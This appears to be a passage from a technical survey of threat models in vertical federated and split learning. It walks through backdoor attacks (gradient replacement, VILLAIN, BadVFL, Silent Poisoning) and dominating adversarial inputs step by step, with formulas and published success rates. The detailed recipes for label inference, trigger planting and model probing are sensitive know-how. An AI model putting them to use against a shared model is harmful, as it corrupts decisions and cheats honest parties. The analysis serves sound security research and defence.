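# Threat models for malicious parties in vertical and split learning: adversarial features and backdoor triggers

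## How vertical and split learning work, and where a malicious party can interfere

Vertical federated learning lets several organisations that hold different facts about the same people train one predictive model without sharing their records. Each organisation, or party, runs its data through its own neural network and sends out only the result, a list of numbers called an embedding. One party collects the embeddings and turns them into a prediction. *Vertical Federated Learning*, a survey by Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), gives the example of WeBank, a Chinese bank that works with an invoice agency to build financial risk models for its business customers.

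The arrangement protects the records, but the party that makes the prediction cannot check where the embeddings it receives came from. A dishonest participant can exploit this in two ways. It can tamper with training so that the joint model learns to produce a chosen result when a secret pattern is present, which is called a backdoor. Or it can leave training alone and send false embeddings to the finished model.

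### One applicant, from records to prediction

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer that wants to predict the underwriting risk of applicants. A wearables firm has their activity data and a clinic has their health records. The insurer is the active party, which means it holds the labels (how risky past customers turned out to be) and the top model, the network that makes the final prediction. The wearables firm and the clinic are passive parties, which supply features and normally see neither the labels nor the top model. If the insurer also supplies features from its own application form, M = 3 parties contribute. In some systems the active party has no features and acts only as a central server.

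*RVFR* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2021), a paper on defending such systems, uses the usual notation. Party i holds features x_i and a bottom model g_i with adjustable weights θ_i. It computes the embedding h_i = g_i(x_i) and sends it to the active party, whose top model f produces the prediction f(h_1, ..., h_M).

Before training, the parties identify the people they have in common, generally using private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that finds the shared identifiers without exposing the rest of anyone's customer list. Training then repeats a short loop.

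In the forward pass, the insurer picks a batch of past customers and sends their identifiers to the other two parties. For each customer, the wearables firm runs her activity record through g_1 and returns h_1, and the clinic does the same with her health record and returns h_2. The insurer computes h_3 from her application form, joins the three vectors end to end and feeds them to f. An embedding is usually much smaller than the data it is computed from. In the *RVFR* experiments, a party with 1,000 text features sends 32 numbers.

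In the backward pass the insurer compares the prediction with the customer's true label y and computes a loss ℓ, a number that grows with the error. It adjusts the top model to lower the loss. It also works out ∂ℓ/∂h_1, the rate at which the loss would change with each number in h_1, and sends this gradient to the wearables firm. The firm completes the calculation for its own weights by the chain rule:

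∂ℓ/∂θ_1 = (∂ℓ/∂h_1) · (∂h_1/∂θ_1)

It then updates g_1, and the clinic does likewise with its own gradient. Over many rounds the parties together minimise

(1/n) Σ_j ℓ(f(h_1, ..., h_M), y) + Σ_i γ(θ_i)

where the first sum runs over the n training samples and γ penalises bottom models that grow too complex. The firm never needs to see y. It does, though, receive a signal that depends on y for every customer in the batch, and this is why labels can leak.

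At inference, when a new person applies, the insurer sends her identifier to the wearables firm and the clinic. They return their embeddings, and f outputs the prediction. No label exists yet, and no gradient flows back.

### How this differs from other distributed training

In horizontal federated learning, the better-known form, the parties hold the same features for different people, as when many phone users help train one next-word predictor on what they type. Each party trains a copy of the model locally and sends the changes in its weights to a server, which combines them and returns the improved model to everyone. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, point out that a horizontal participant ends up with the full model and predicts alone, so nobody else can interfere when it makes a prediction.

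Split learning cuts a neural network in two and gives the halves to different owners. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) describes several versions. In the simplest, each radiology centre runs its own patients' scans through the first layers, up to a "cut layer", and sends the output to a server that holds the remaining layers. The server returns only the gradients at the cut. Embeddings and gradients travel as they do in the insurer's case, but the centres hold the same kind of data on different patients, and a prediction needs one centre and the server. In another version, a radiology centre and a pathology lab hold different data on the same patients, and the server concatenates their outputs. This version is vertical learning, and in their survey Liu and colleagues treat split and vertical learning as the same whenever the top model is trainable.

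| | Horizontal federated learning | Split learning across samples | Vertical learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Same features, different people | Same features, different people | Different features, same people |
| What the parties send | Model updates | Embeddings | Embeddings |
| Who takes part in a prediction | One party alone | One client and the server | The active party and every passive party |
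| Reach of a false embedding at inference | None, since nobody sends one | The client's own sample | Any person in the shared pool |

The last row shows why results about attacks on "split learning" need careful interpretation. In the simplest version, a radiology centre that sends a false embedding spoils its own patient's diagnosis, whereas the wearables firm can spoil the insurer's decision, which rests partly on the clinic's honest data.

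A third setting has the same vertical layout but no rival parties. *CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) considers sensors, such as those in a phone and a watch, that send embeddings to a "fusion centre" for a joint prediction. One operator owns all the sensors and can protect the training, so an attacker can interfere only afterwards, by compromising some of the devices.

### Why the insurer cannot do without a party, or look behind its numbers

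The top model was trained on all three embeddings together, and each bottom model stays with the party that trained it. If the wearables firm drops out, a third of the expected input is missing, and the insurer has no network that can produce it. Zhao and colleagues note that removing a suspected party generally means rebuilding the whole system, so they rank limiting the damage of an attack above merely detecting it.

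The insurer cannot ask to see the activity data either, because the arrangement is meant to avoid sharing that data and privacy law often forbids sharing it. The insurer instead receives a vector that no human can interpret. The clinic's vector offers no obvious check on it, because the two parties measure different things. Encryption does not stop a party from sending a false embedding, since cryptographic protocols hide embeddings and gradients in transit but preserve the result of the computation. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, one backdoor attack that swaps gradients still works under homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted numbers.

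A malicious passive party can therefore send any embedding it likes, both during training and at inference. During training it can also update its bottom model with altered gradients instead of the ones it received. It cannot edit the labels, the top model or the embeddings of honest parties. The studies disagree on how much it knows about them.

### The two attacks, defined

A backdoor has two aims at once. The model must stay accurate on ordinary samples, and it must give the attacker's target class τ whenever the trigger is present. Liu and colleagues write this as the minimisation of a two-part loss:

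(1/N_clean) Σ_clean ℓ(ŷ, y) + (1/N_poisoned) Σ_poisoned ℓ(ŷ, τ)

Here ŷ is the joint prediction; the first sum covers untouched training samples and the second covers those that carry the trigger. Suppose the wearables firm wants the system to predict "low risk". During training, it adds one fixed vector to h_1 for customers it believes are low-risk. The top model learns to use this vector as a shortcut for predicting low risk. When an unhealthy accomplice later applies for cover, the firm adds the same vector to his embedding. It sends unmodified embeddings for everyone else, and the system works normally.

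An attacker can also put the trigger in the raw data. The *RVFR* experiments use a collection of tagged photographs, in which the trigger is a value of 1 for the last text feature and the target class is "buildings".

The wearables firm cannot minimise the two-part loss directly, because it controls neither the labels nor f. It has to arrange its own inputs so that the insurer's honest training minimises that loss. Because the firm normally cannot see who is low-risk, many backdoor attacks begin with label inference, which means working out labels from gradients or embeddings.

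Adversarial features need no such preparation. The attacker takes the trained model as it finds it and looks for the embedding that solves

min over h_adv of ℓ(f(h_adv, h_benign), y_A)

where h_adv stands for everything the malicious parties send, h_benign for everything the honest ones send, and y_A for the class the attacker wants. A toy example with made-up numbers shows the mechanism. Let each embedding be a single number and let the top model accept an applicant when h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 is above zero. An applicant with h_1 = 0.5, h_2 = −1 and h_3 = 0.2 scores −1.3, and the insurer turns him down. If the wearables firm sends h_1 = 2 instead, the score is 0.2 and he gets his policy, although the clinic's evidence counts double and points the other way.

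The firm could choose 2 exactly only because it knew the weights and the other two embeddings. An attacker without that knowledge has to estimate them or send a large value without knowing whether it will work. The formula does not limit the size of h_adv. A limit such as ‖h_adv − h_1‖ ≤ ε, which keeps the false embedding within a distance ε of the true one, is an additional assumption about the attacker.

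*RVFR* and *CoPur* use the same minimisation to describe different attacks, so the formula alone does not identify the threat model. In *RVFR*, it describes what malicious parties do at inference with samples that carry a trigger, after they have poisoned the training. In *CoPur*, the training was clean and the samples carry no trigger.

The term "backdoor" is not used consistently. Pang and colleagues study inputs that dominate the joint prediction of a well-trained model almost regardless of what the other parties send, and the survey by Liu and colleagues classifies these as targeted backdoors. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) calls its method a "triggerless backdoor", but its attacker follows the protocol throughout training while recording embeddings, then substitutes malicious ones at inference. If a backdoor is something the model learns in training, neither attack is one, and both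 belong with adversarial features.

Either kind of attack can be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attacker wants a particular class, such as "low risk" for the accomplice. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong answer, so it maximises the distance between the prediction and the true label instead of performing the minimisation above. A party that only wants to disrupt predictions may not need to send anything. *CoPur* also counts withheld embeddings as an attack, because a missing block of input can change the prediction. A sensor that has failed has the same effect as one that deliberately withholds its embeddings.

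### What a threat model has to specify, and how to score an attack

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For these systems five settings matter most.

- Phase: whether the attacker acts in training, at inference or in both.
- Knowledge: which labels, models, embeddings or predictions it can see beyond its own.
- α, the fraction of malicious parties. If only the wearables firm is dishonest, α = 1/3.
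- β, the fraction of poisoned samples. If the firm adds its trigger to 1,000 of 100,000 training records, β = 0.01. An attack that leaves training alone has β = 0.
- Magnitude: the length of a submitted embedding, or of its difference from the true one. Some papers measure length in the ordinary Euclidean way, others by the largest single coordinate. Some attackers multiply the embedding by an amplification factor so that it weighs more in the top model.

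Researchers use three measures to evaluate an attack. Main-task accuracy is the accuracy on samples that nobody attacked, and a backdoor that sharply lowers it is easy to notice. Attack success rate is the share of attacked samples that the system assigns to the attacker's chosen class, so it applies only to targeted attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked samples that the system still classifies correctly.

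Attack success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% when there are two classes and every attacked sample truly belongs to the class the attacker isn't targeting. With more classes, they can add up to less. For example, suppose the firm tries to pass off 100 high-risk applicants as low-risk, and after a defence the model classifies 10 as low-risk, 70 as medium and 20 as high. The attack success rate is only 10%, but robust accuracy is 20%, and the insurer still misprices 80 policies.

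Papers define their metrics differently, which can mislead readers. Zhao and colleagues report main-task accuracy and robust accuracy (which they call utility recovery) as macro-F1, a score that combines precision and recall within each class and then averages over classes, so small classes count as much as large ones. They also average attack success over all true classes, including the target class itself. If the target class is low-risk, for example, a low-risk sample that is correctly classified counts as a success. An attack with no effect would therefore score, on average over the possible targets, one divided by the number of classes, or 50% with two classes and 10% with ten. One attack in their results reaches 49.86% on a two-class dataset, which is about what an attack with no effect would score.

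Researchers describe the attacker in four broad ways. One view is that the main danger is a backdoor planted during training, because a passive party takes part in both training and inference and can teach the model a trigger that it later supplies itself. Another is that false features at inference are enough, and *ADI* and *Is the Trigger Essential?* both attack models trained without interference. In the worst-case view of *RVFR* and *CoPur*, a minority of parties may send embeddings of any size, and the defender should not rely on those parties lacking knowledge. Zhao and colleagues argue that published attacks assume knowledge no real passive party would have, and they propose assuming that the attacker has no prior knowledge of the task.

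## The case that the main danger is a backdoor planted in training

In the toy example of the insurer, the wearables firm could get one rejected applicant accepted only because it knew the top model's weights and the other parties' embeddings. With a backdoor, the firm needs neither. Once the insurer's model has learned the trigger, the firm can add it to any applicant's embedding without working out anything about that applicant, and expect the same decision.

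In most other kinds of machine learning, a backdoor attacker who has poisoned the training data still has to get the trigger into the finished model's input, for instance by sticking a printed pattern on an object that a camera will photograph. A passive party in vertical learning already has that access, because the active party asks it for an embedding at every prediction. Zhao and colleagues count this as one of two advantages that vertical learning gives the attacker. The other is that the party can write the trigger straight into the embedding, which is free of limits such as the valid range of a pixel.

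The insurer would also find little sign of the backdoor before the firm uses it, because a test on held-out customers measures little beyond main-task accuracy. In *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning*, Liu, Yi and Chen (2020) used a trigger that appeared in fewer than 1% of samples and noted that a validation set would hardly reveal it. The firm can leave the backdoor dormant for months and then use it for a single accomplice.

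### Why missing labels are the central difficulty

In an ordinary backdoor attack, called a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to samples of any class and changes their labels to the target class. The wearables firm cannot edit labels, so it has to run a clean-label attack, adding the trigger only to samples that already belong to the target class.

Suppose the firm marks 1,000 customers at random, and they are low, medium and high risk in the usual proportions. The trigger then carries no information about risk, so training doesn't teach the top model to use it. If all 1,000 are low-risk, the trigger predicts the label perfectly. So the firm first has to find out which customers are low-risk.

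In the simplest systems the gradient gives the answer away. Liu, Yi and Chen describe a design in which the active party has no trainable layers. Each party outputs one number per class, the active party adds these up into a total H_j for each class j, and a softmax function converts the totals into probabilities S_j. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient is

∂ℓ/∂H_j = S_j − 1 if j is the true class, and S_j otherwise.

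Suppose the model gives a customer probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for low, medium and high risk, and she is high-risk. The firm receives the gradient (0.2, 0.3, −0.5), where the only negative number marks her true class. To plant a backdoor, the firm can instead update its bottom model with (−0.8, 0.3, 0.5), the gradient it would have received if she had been low-risk.

An insurer can close this leak by putting a trainable top model between the embeddings and the prediction, because the gradient then depends on weights that the firm does not know. The following attacks get around this defense in different ways.

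### Gradient replacement

For systems with a trainable top model, Liu, Yi and Chen, who worked at WeBank, propose an attack that never recovers the labels. It needs one training sample that the attacker knows to be in the target class, which they consider usually not too difficult to get. The wearables firm might, for example, employ someone who holds a policy with the insurer and knows that it rated him low-risk. The attack then runs alongside normal training:

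1. The firm waits until the known low-risk customer appears in a batch and records the gradient that the insurer returns for him, g_rec. It refreshes this record whenever he appears again.
2. It picks out the customers whose records carry the trigger, whatever their true class.
3. For these customers it throws away the gradient it received and updates its bottom model with the recorded one, multiplied by an amplification factor λ:

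   θ_1 ← θ_1 − η · λ · g_rec · (∂h_1/∂θ_1)

   where η is the learning rate.
4. For everyone else it uses the gradients it received.

The recorded gradient shows how to change an embedding so that the top model rates it as lower risk. The firm applies this gradient to triggered records, which trains its bottom model to place them among the embeddings of low-risk customers. Gradients shrink as a model learns to classify a sample well, so the copied gradient would weaken without amplification. Liu, Yi and Chen set the amplification factor λ to 10 in most of their experiments.

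A trainable top model can undo this work. It trains on the shifted embeddings with their true labels, so it can learn that this region means "high risk". To prevent that, the attacker sends a small random vector in place of each triggered embedding during training, but still updates its own bottom model with the copied gradient. It sends the bottom model's real output only at inference. In this variant, the top model never receives a triggered embedding during training, so the backdoor is in the attacker's own bottom model.

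Liu, Yi and Chen tested the attack with two passive parties, one of them malicious. On NUS-WIDE, the tagged photographs on which *RVFR* later tested the same trigger, 152 of 60,000 training samples already carried the text feature. Of these, 125 showed animals and only 3 showed buildings, the target class. On MNIST, the handwritten digits, the attacker brightened four pixels in 600 of 60,000 training images. When the active party had no trainable layers, the backdoor and the main task both reached high accuracy. When it had one trainable layer of 32 units, the backdoor worked on the photographs but failed on the digits, even with the random vectors. The layer also raised main-task accuracy on the digits from 95.7% to 97.1%, so the active party had reason to add it even without the attack.

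Later results were just as uneven. Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, reran gradient replacement on four datasets. Its success rate on triggered samples was 98.93% for breast-tissue images, 51.98% for film reviews, 44.07% for CIFAR-10 images and 19.21% for ImageNet images. They attribute the poor results to the fact that the attack depends on which target sample the attacker knows and ignores the information that the other parties supply.

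The active party can also alter the gradients it sends back, though studies disagree about how much this harms the main task. Liu, Yi and Chen found that gradient sparsification, which sets small gradients to zero, weakened the backdoor on NUS-WIDE without hurting the main task. In *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (2021), sparsification and added noise weakened the backdoor only when they also significantly reduced main-task accuracy. The same paper tried training on disguised labels, which helped only when the disguise blurred the classes together as well as swapping their names. Swapping alone failed because the attacker's known sample and the rest of its class all get the same new label, so the gradient copied from that sample still points to the right class.

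### VILLAIN

*VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also starts from one known sample of the target class, but uses it to find others. The firm can then mark those customers with a trigger, and the insurer's own training changes the top model so that it associates the trigger with "low risk".

To find low-risk customers, the firm uses a technique called embedding swapping. When customer i first comes up in a batch, the firm sends her true embedding and notes the gradient g_i that comes back. The next time she comes up, it sends the embedding of the known low-risk customer in her place and receives a new gradient ĝ_i. If she is also low-risk, the substitute fits her label and the loss stays small. If she is high-risk, the substitute contradicts her label, the loss jumps and so does the gradient. The firm therefore infers that she is low-risk when

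‖ĝ_i‖ / ‖g_i‖ ≤ r and ‖g_i‖ ≤ m

where r and m are thresholds that the attacker sets. With made-up numbers, a gradient that grows from 0.20 to 0.25 after the swap suggests a match, and one that grows from 0.20 to 1.60 does not. The second condition excludes customers about whom the model was already badly wrong, since a large original gradient can make the ratio look small whatever the label. The attacker skips the first few epochs (passes through the training data), when gradients are too unstable to interpret.

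Every swap puts a false embedding into the training data, so the attacker wants to make few swaps. Bai and colleagues train a small classifier on the results of earlier swaps and use it to choose the most promising candidates, 14 out of each batch of 128 on CIFAR-10. They also vary the substitute embedding, drawing it from samples they have already assigned to the target class, because an active party might notice if the same vector kept arriving.

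The second stage plants the trigger. The attacker adds a fixed pattern E to the embeddings of the samples it has identified:

E = mask ⊗ (b · Δ), with Δ = (+δ, +δ, −δ, −δ, ...)

The mask selects the coordinates that vary most from sample to sample, and ⊗ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The number δ is the average standard deviation of the selected coordinates, and b, normally 0.4, sets the trigger's strength. If δ is 0.5, the trigger shifts each selected coordinate up or down by 0.2. Bai and colleagues chose coordinates that vary widely because an added shift is harder to notice there. Their choice doesn't establish whether a defender can count on an attacker to keep the shift this small.

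During training, the attacker randomly drops some coordinates from the mask and varies the trigger's strength between 0.6 and 1.2 times normal, which keeps the top model from responding only to one exact pattern. At inference, it sends the full trigger without randomness. Before the attack begins, the attacker trains its own bottom model with a raised learning rate so that the top model relies more on its embeddings.

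Bai and colleagues tested VILLAIN on four image datasets and two financial ones, splitting the features equally between two parties. The attacker poisoned 1% of the training samples (β = 0.01). The table gives their published averages in per cent. The middle column is for a variant that kept the label inference but overwrote part of the embedding with a conventional fixed pattern.

| Dataset | Samples marked as target class that really were | Success with a fixed replacement trigger | Success with VILLAIN |
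|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.03 | 96.53 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.08 | 23.66 | 98.68 |
| ImageNette | 90.41 | 32.39 | 92.79 |
| CINIC-10 | 93.19 | 64.56 | 99.55 |
| Bank Marketing | 94.05 | 59.43 | 97.84 |
| Give-Me-Some-Credit | 95.18 | 92.27 | 100.00 |

On CIFAR-10, knowing the labels was not enough, since the fixed trigger failed three times out of four with the same label inference. The additive trigger worked even with quite poor labels, succeeding 79% of the time when Bai and colleagues combined it with an older inference method that was right about only 68% of the samples it marked.

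Two further results support the claim that an attacker does not need the top model. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate stayed between 96.8% and 98.7% as the top model grew from three layers to seven, even though the attacker knew nothing about its structure. Main-task accuracy fell only from 79.26% to 77.74%, which an insurer with no clean run for comparison could easily miss.

### Triggers in the raw data

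A party can also put the trigger in its own records and let its bottom model turn them into embeddings. In *BadVFL*, Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro (2023) gave the attacker a small set of extra labelled examples (40 images for CIFAR-10). The attacker runs these through its bottom model and trains a classifier on the embeddings, as a stand-in for the top model it cannot see. It then uses this classifier to estimate the labels of the real training samples.

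It then chooses a source class and a target class, for example airplanes that it wants the system to classify as automobiles. It computes a saliency map, which shows where in an image a small change would affect the loss most, and places a patch of 5 × 5 pixels there. It adjusts the triggered airplanes so that their embeddings lie close to those of automobiles, by minimising

Σ ‖g_1(x_airplane + δ) − g_1(x_automobile)‖²

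where g_1 is its bottom model and δ is now the change to the image, whose size the attacker limits. Finally it takes some training samples that it believes to be automobiles and replaces its half of each with a triggered airplane. The active party still labels these samples "automobile", and so its own training links the trigger to that class.

With 10% of the target class poisoned, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-10. Since the dataset has ten equal classes, that is about 1% of all training samples, the same share as in VILLAIN, but main-task accuracy fell further, from 81% to 77%. Poisoning half the target class raised success to 93% and cut accuracy to 70%. Poisoning 1% of the class left accuracy at 81%, but success dropped to 61%. With this method, a more reliable backdoor is also easier to notice because it reduces accuracy more.

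The attacker also has to decide when to stop inferring labels and start poisoning. In a run of 100 rounds, Naseri and colleagues got their 85% by switching at round 60. Switching at round 10 gave 35%, because the label estimates were still poor, and switching at round 90 gave 37%, because too few rounds remained for the model to learn the trigger. A real attacker gets only one training run, so it can't try several switching points. Naseri and colleagues suggest switching when the main model reaches about 70% of its final accuracy, but a passive party would have to guess when that happens.

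Xuan and colleagues also call their attack BadVFL. It needs only one known sample of the target class. In each batch, the attacker replaces its features for a few samples with those of the known sample, then compares the direction of each returned gradient with that of the known sample's gradient. Samples of the same class tend to produce gradients that point in the same direction, so a close match suggests a shared label. VILLAIN uses the gradient's length for the same purpose.

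In a clean-label attack, if a triggered sample still looks like a typical member of the target class, the top model can predict the label from the ordinary features and never learn the trigger. Xuan and colleagues therefore replace the attacker's features in each chosen sample with those of a random sample from the same batch before adding the trigger. The ordinary features then vary at random while the label stays the same, so the trigger becomes the only reliable clue to the label in that party's data. With 1% of training samples poisoned, they report success rates of 93% to 99% on the four datasets where gradient replacement had given uneven results. The triggers were a white square in the images and the inserted word "[START]" in the film reviews.

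A raw-data trigger has to pass through the bottom model, which was trained to extract whatever helps the main task and may discard most of a small patch. Zhao and colleagues say this is probably why embedding triggers outperformed raw-data triggers in their tests on satellite images, with both two and sixteen parties. Bai and colleagues also tested raw-data triggers. A patch of size 3 achieved 99.70% success on CIFAR-10, but on the larger images of ImageNette, a patch of size 14 achieved only 41.69%, and the attacker needed size 42 to reach 98.66%.

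Raw-data triggers still matter because they suit an attacker who can alter a party's records but not the software that computes its embeddings. An accomplice outside the firm might even supply the trigger at inference. If the backdoor responds to a particular pattern of activity, he could produce it by wearing his tracker at agreed hours.

In more recent work, *Silent Poisoning*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) treat the two locations as parts of one attack surface and develop an attack for each. Their input-space attack uses the gradients exchanged in training to make small changes to local records, so it doesn't need a stand-in for the top model like the one Naseri and colleagues trained. Their latent-space attack steers the party's embeddings towards those of the target class. Both attacks penalise changes that would make the poisoned data stand out statistically, and Li and colleagues introduce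 a measure of statistical consistency to guide the balance between strength and concealment. They report that the attacks have high success rates and remain difficult to detect. A defender might do better by looking for a different kind of irregularity, since an attack tuned to one measure of stealth will tend to score well on that measure.

Most of these methods extract label information from gradients, so an active party might be able to protect itself by making its gradients less informative. This would not stop the backdoor proposed in *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025), which does not rely on gradient information from the server.

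### What each attack requires

The success rates published from 2020 to 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. Each group chose its own models and settings, usually with two parties and images cut in half, and later retests differ sharply. In the 2026 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 9.99%. The designs still show what an attacker needs. None of the four attacks with published step-by-step designs in the table below requires the top model's weights or the honest parties' embeddings, which is the best argument for taking backdoors seriously. All four require the attacker to take part in training and to have some knowledge of the target class. *Is the Trigger Essential?* describes an attack that does not tamper with training.

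| Attack | Knowledge needed at the start | What the party does in training | What it does at inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient replacement (Liu, Yi and Chen) | One sample of the target class | Updates its bottom model with a copied gradient for triggered records; sends random vectors for them if the top model is trainable | Runs a triggered record through its altered bottom model |
| VILLAIN (Bai and colleagues) | One sample of the target class | Swaps embeddings to infer labels, then adds the trigger to embeddings of the target class | Adds the trigger to the embedding |
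| BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | Labelled examples that include the source and target classes | Trains a stand-in classifier, then replaces target-class records with triggered source-class ones | Puts the trigger in a source-class record |
| BadVFL (Xuan and colleagues) | One sample of the target class | Compares gradient directions to infer labels, then scrambles its features and adds the trigger | Puts the trigger in the record |
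| Silent Poisoning (Li and colleagues) | No labels; the input-space version uses the gradients it receives | Makes small changes to records, or steers embeddings towards the target class | Alters the record or the embedding, depending on the version |

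## The case that false features at inference are enough

A backdoor attacker has to act during training. The wearables firm may have trained honestly and found a reason to cheat only later, or a criminal may have broken into its servers after the insurer's system went live. By then it is too late to poison the training, but the firm's servers still supply part of the top model's input at every prediction. If a false embedding is enough to produce the wrong decision, honest training does not protect the insurer, and searching the model for hidden triggers will find nothing.

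Most of this case rests on two studies from 2022. Pang and colleagues looked for inputs that override the other parties' inputs altogether. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party*, measured how much of the data a single dishonest party has to hold for its attack to work. The success rates are dated, since they come from the models of that time and mostly from two-party systems, but the reasoning behind the attacks still applies.

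### Inputs that override the other parties

An ordinary adversarial example changes the prediction for one sample. If the firm works out a false input for one rejected applicant and reuses it for another, whose health records differ, it will probably fail. Pang and colleagues define something stronger, an adversarial dominating input, which fixes the output whatever the other parties send. An input x_A* of the attacker is dominating if

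Var over x_B of f(x_A*, x_B) ≤ ε

where f is the joint model's score for one class, x_B is the honest parties' data, which varies as it normally would from person to person, and ε is a small number. A variance of zero would mean that the clinic's records make no difference at all.

Nobody can try every possible x_B, so the experiments pair x_A* with each of the other party's test records and count how often the system outputs the class the attacker wants. The input counts as dominating if this happens for at least 95% of these records, or 99% in a stricter version.

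### Why such inputs exist

The argument is easiest to see in logistic regression, where each party computes a weighted sum of its own features and a coordinator adds up the sums:

f = σ(θ_A · x_A + θ_B · x_B), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Suppose the clinic's term ranges from −3 to 3 across applicants. If the firm's term is 0, the clinic's data determine the output, which ranges from about 0.05 to 0.95. If the firm's term is 10, the total ranges from 7 to 13, and the output is above 0.999 for every applicant. The curve is almost flat in that range, so the clinic's data barely affect the output.

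Pang and colleagues prove the general case by approximating the distribution of the honest data with a mixture of Gaussians and showing that the variance of the output shrinks to zero as θ_A · x_A goes to minus infinity. This requires that the attacker's input has no limit and that its weights are not all zero. For split neural networks, they assume a top model with one layer and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the attacker pushes the sum far enough below zero, the output is 0 for everybody.

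The ReLU result is weaker than it looks, because ReLU holds a score constant only when its input is negative. A score that the attacker pushes upwards still varies with the clinic's data as much as before. So the proof shows that the firm could hold the "high risk" score at zero for every applicant, but only experiments can settle whether it could make "low risk" win among several classes. The proof also doesn't cover deeper top models, and it fails if the insurer rescales every embedding to a fixed length, since the firm's embedding can then no longer grow without limit.

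Pang and colleagues give a second proof for attackers who keep their inputs within a realistic range. It shows that dominating inputs exist if the range satisfies a certain inequality, which a particular system's range may not satisfy.

### How the firm could find one

The firm does not know the clinic's model, so it has to estimate how the joint prediction responds to the clinic's data. The method goes as follows:

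1. The firm recruits a few people who have records at the clinic and will share them. In the experiments 20 records were enough.
2. These accomplices also give the clinic slightly altered copies of their records, for instance by opening new accounts.
3. The insurer announces whose prediction comes next, so the firm knows when an accomplice is up. It sends its current candidate input and reads the result.
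4. It compares the results for a record and its altered copy. The difference is an estimate of the saliency of the clinic's data, which means how strongly the output still responds to them.
5. It changes its input to reduce a weighted sum, α · (saliency) + β · (loss on the target class), where α and β here are just weights. It carries the change over to the next accomplice and repeats the process.

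In a stealthier version, the firm changes each feature by no more than its variance in ordinary data. Only a few accomplices are needed because the changes required for different records point in much the same direction. When Pang and colleagues rebuilt the changes from only five basic directions, the resulting inputs still dominated over 80% of the other party's samples on MNIST and nearly 100% on CIFAR-10.

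They tested the method on six datasets with two parties, using the open-source frameworks FATE and FedML. They used logistic regression for Credit and Vehicle, and split neural networks for NUS-WIDE, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each MNIST and CIFAR-10 image was cut in half. In VQA v2.0, one party held images and the other asked questions about them. The table gives the percentage of the attacker's inputs that were dominating at the 95% threshold. For VQA, an image counted only if it dominated every question about it.

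| Dataset | Before any change | Unlimited changes | Limited changes | Limited changes, invented records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 0.00 | 45.2 | 40.0 | 14.9 |
| Credit | 25.0 | 99.0 | 54.1 | 54.0 |
| Vehicle | 0.86 | 96.4 | 87.1 | 57.2 |
| MNIST | 0.87 | 78.8 | 33.9 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.63 | 97.7 | 91.3 | 69.3 |
| VQA v2.0 | 0.80 | 41.5 | 10.9 | 21.4 |

For the last column, the attacker knew only the range of the other party's features and generated 20 random records within that range. Someone would still have to get these records into the other party's system, because the method needs joint predictions for them.

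The Credit figures are weak evidence because about 25,000 of the 30,000 customers in that dataset belong to the same class, and random inputs dominated 52.7% of the time. The other rows are better evidence, and they probably understate the danger. On MNIST with limited changes, only a third of the inputs reached the threshold, but the average input still produced the target class for 85.82% of the other party's records, compared with 47.54% for unaltered inputs. The average per input is closer to the attack success rate in the earlier sections.

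On average across the six datasets, 3.44% of ordinary adversarial examples were dominating, compared with 58.79% of the inputs that Pang and colleagues designed to be dominating.

### Fuzz testing

Developers can look for dominating inputs before an attacker does. In fuzzing, software testers feed a program randomly altered inputs and keep the ones that reach new parts of the code to alter again. Pang and colleagues adapt fuzzing by keeping the inputs that lower the other party's saliency.

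The test adds noise to a normal input from the first party, then pairs the altered input with the other party's records one after another. When the joint prediction matches the target, the test strengthens the features that the prediction relied on. When it doesn't, the test weakens features that mattered only to the wrong prediction. If the prediction is the same for all the records, the test has found a dominating input. If the predictions differ but the other party's saliency has fallen, the test returns the input to the queue. The other party reveals only a single saliency score, not its records.

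In 12 hours, fuzzing turned 773 of 1,000 starting inputs into dominating ones on CIFAR-10 and 113 of 1,000 on MNIST. On Vehicle, it found 392 dominating inputs from 500 starting ones in two hours. Fuzzing needs the honest party's cooperation, so it is a way to measure exposure, not an attack. It also can't show that a system is safe, because it may miss inputs that a longer search would find.

### The honest party's lost income

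Many proposed federated learning schemes pay each party per prediction, in proportion to how much its data contributed. A dominating input makes the honest party's contribution look negligible, so the attacker also collects most of the honest party's pay.

Pang and colleagues estimated the effect by measuring how strongly the output responds to each party's features and scaling the two figures to add up to one. With normal inputs on NUS-WIDE, the attacker would earn 0.492 of the reward and the honest party 0.508. With dominating inputs, the attacker would earn 0.859 and the honest party 0.141. If the insurer divided a dollar per prediction in these proportions, the clinic would earn about 14 cents instead of 51, even though its data would be as good as before. On CIFAR-10, the honest party's share fell from 0.575 to 0.252.

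These figures are estimates because neither framework included a payment system, and they depend on the formula used. On the question-answering task, the honest party's share under attack was still 0.648 by the same measure. By a different measure, which tests whether the answer changes when other questions and images are swapped in, the attacker received the entire share.

The firm can cause this harm even when the predictions are correct. It could guess an applicant's correct class and send the dominating input for that class. The insurer would see reasonable decisions and underpay the clinic. But if the firm did this for every applicant, its own guesses would in effect replace the joint model, and accuracy would fall to what the firm's data alone can support.

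### Hijacking the model with a share of the features

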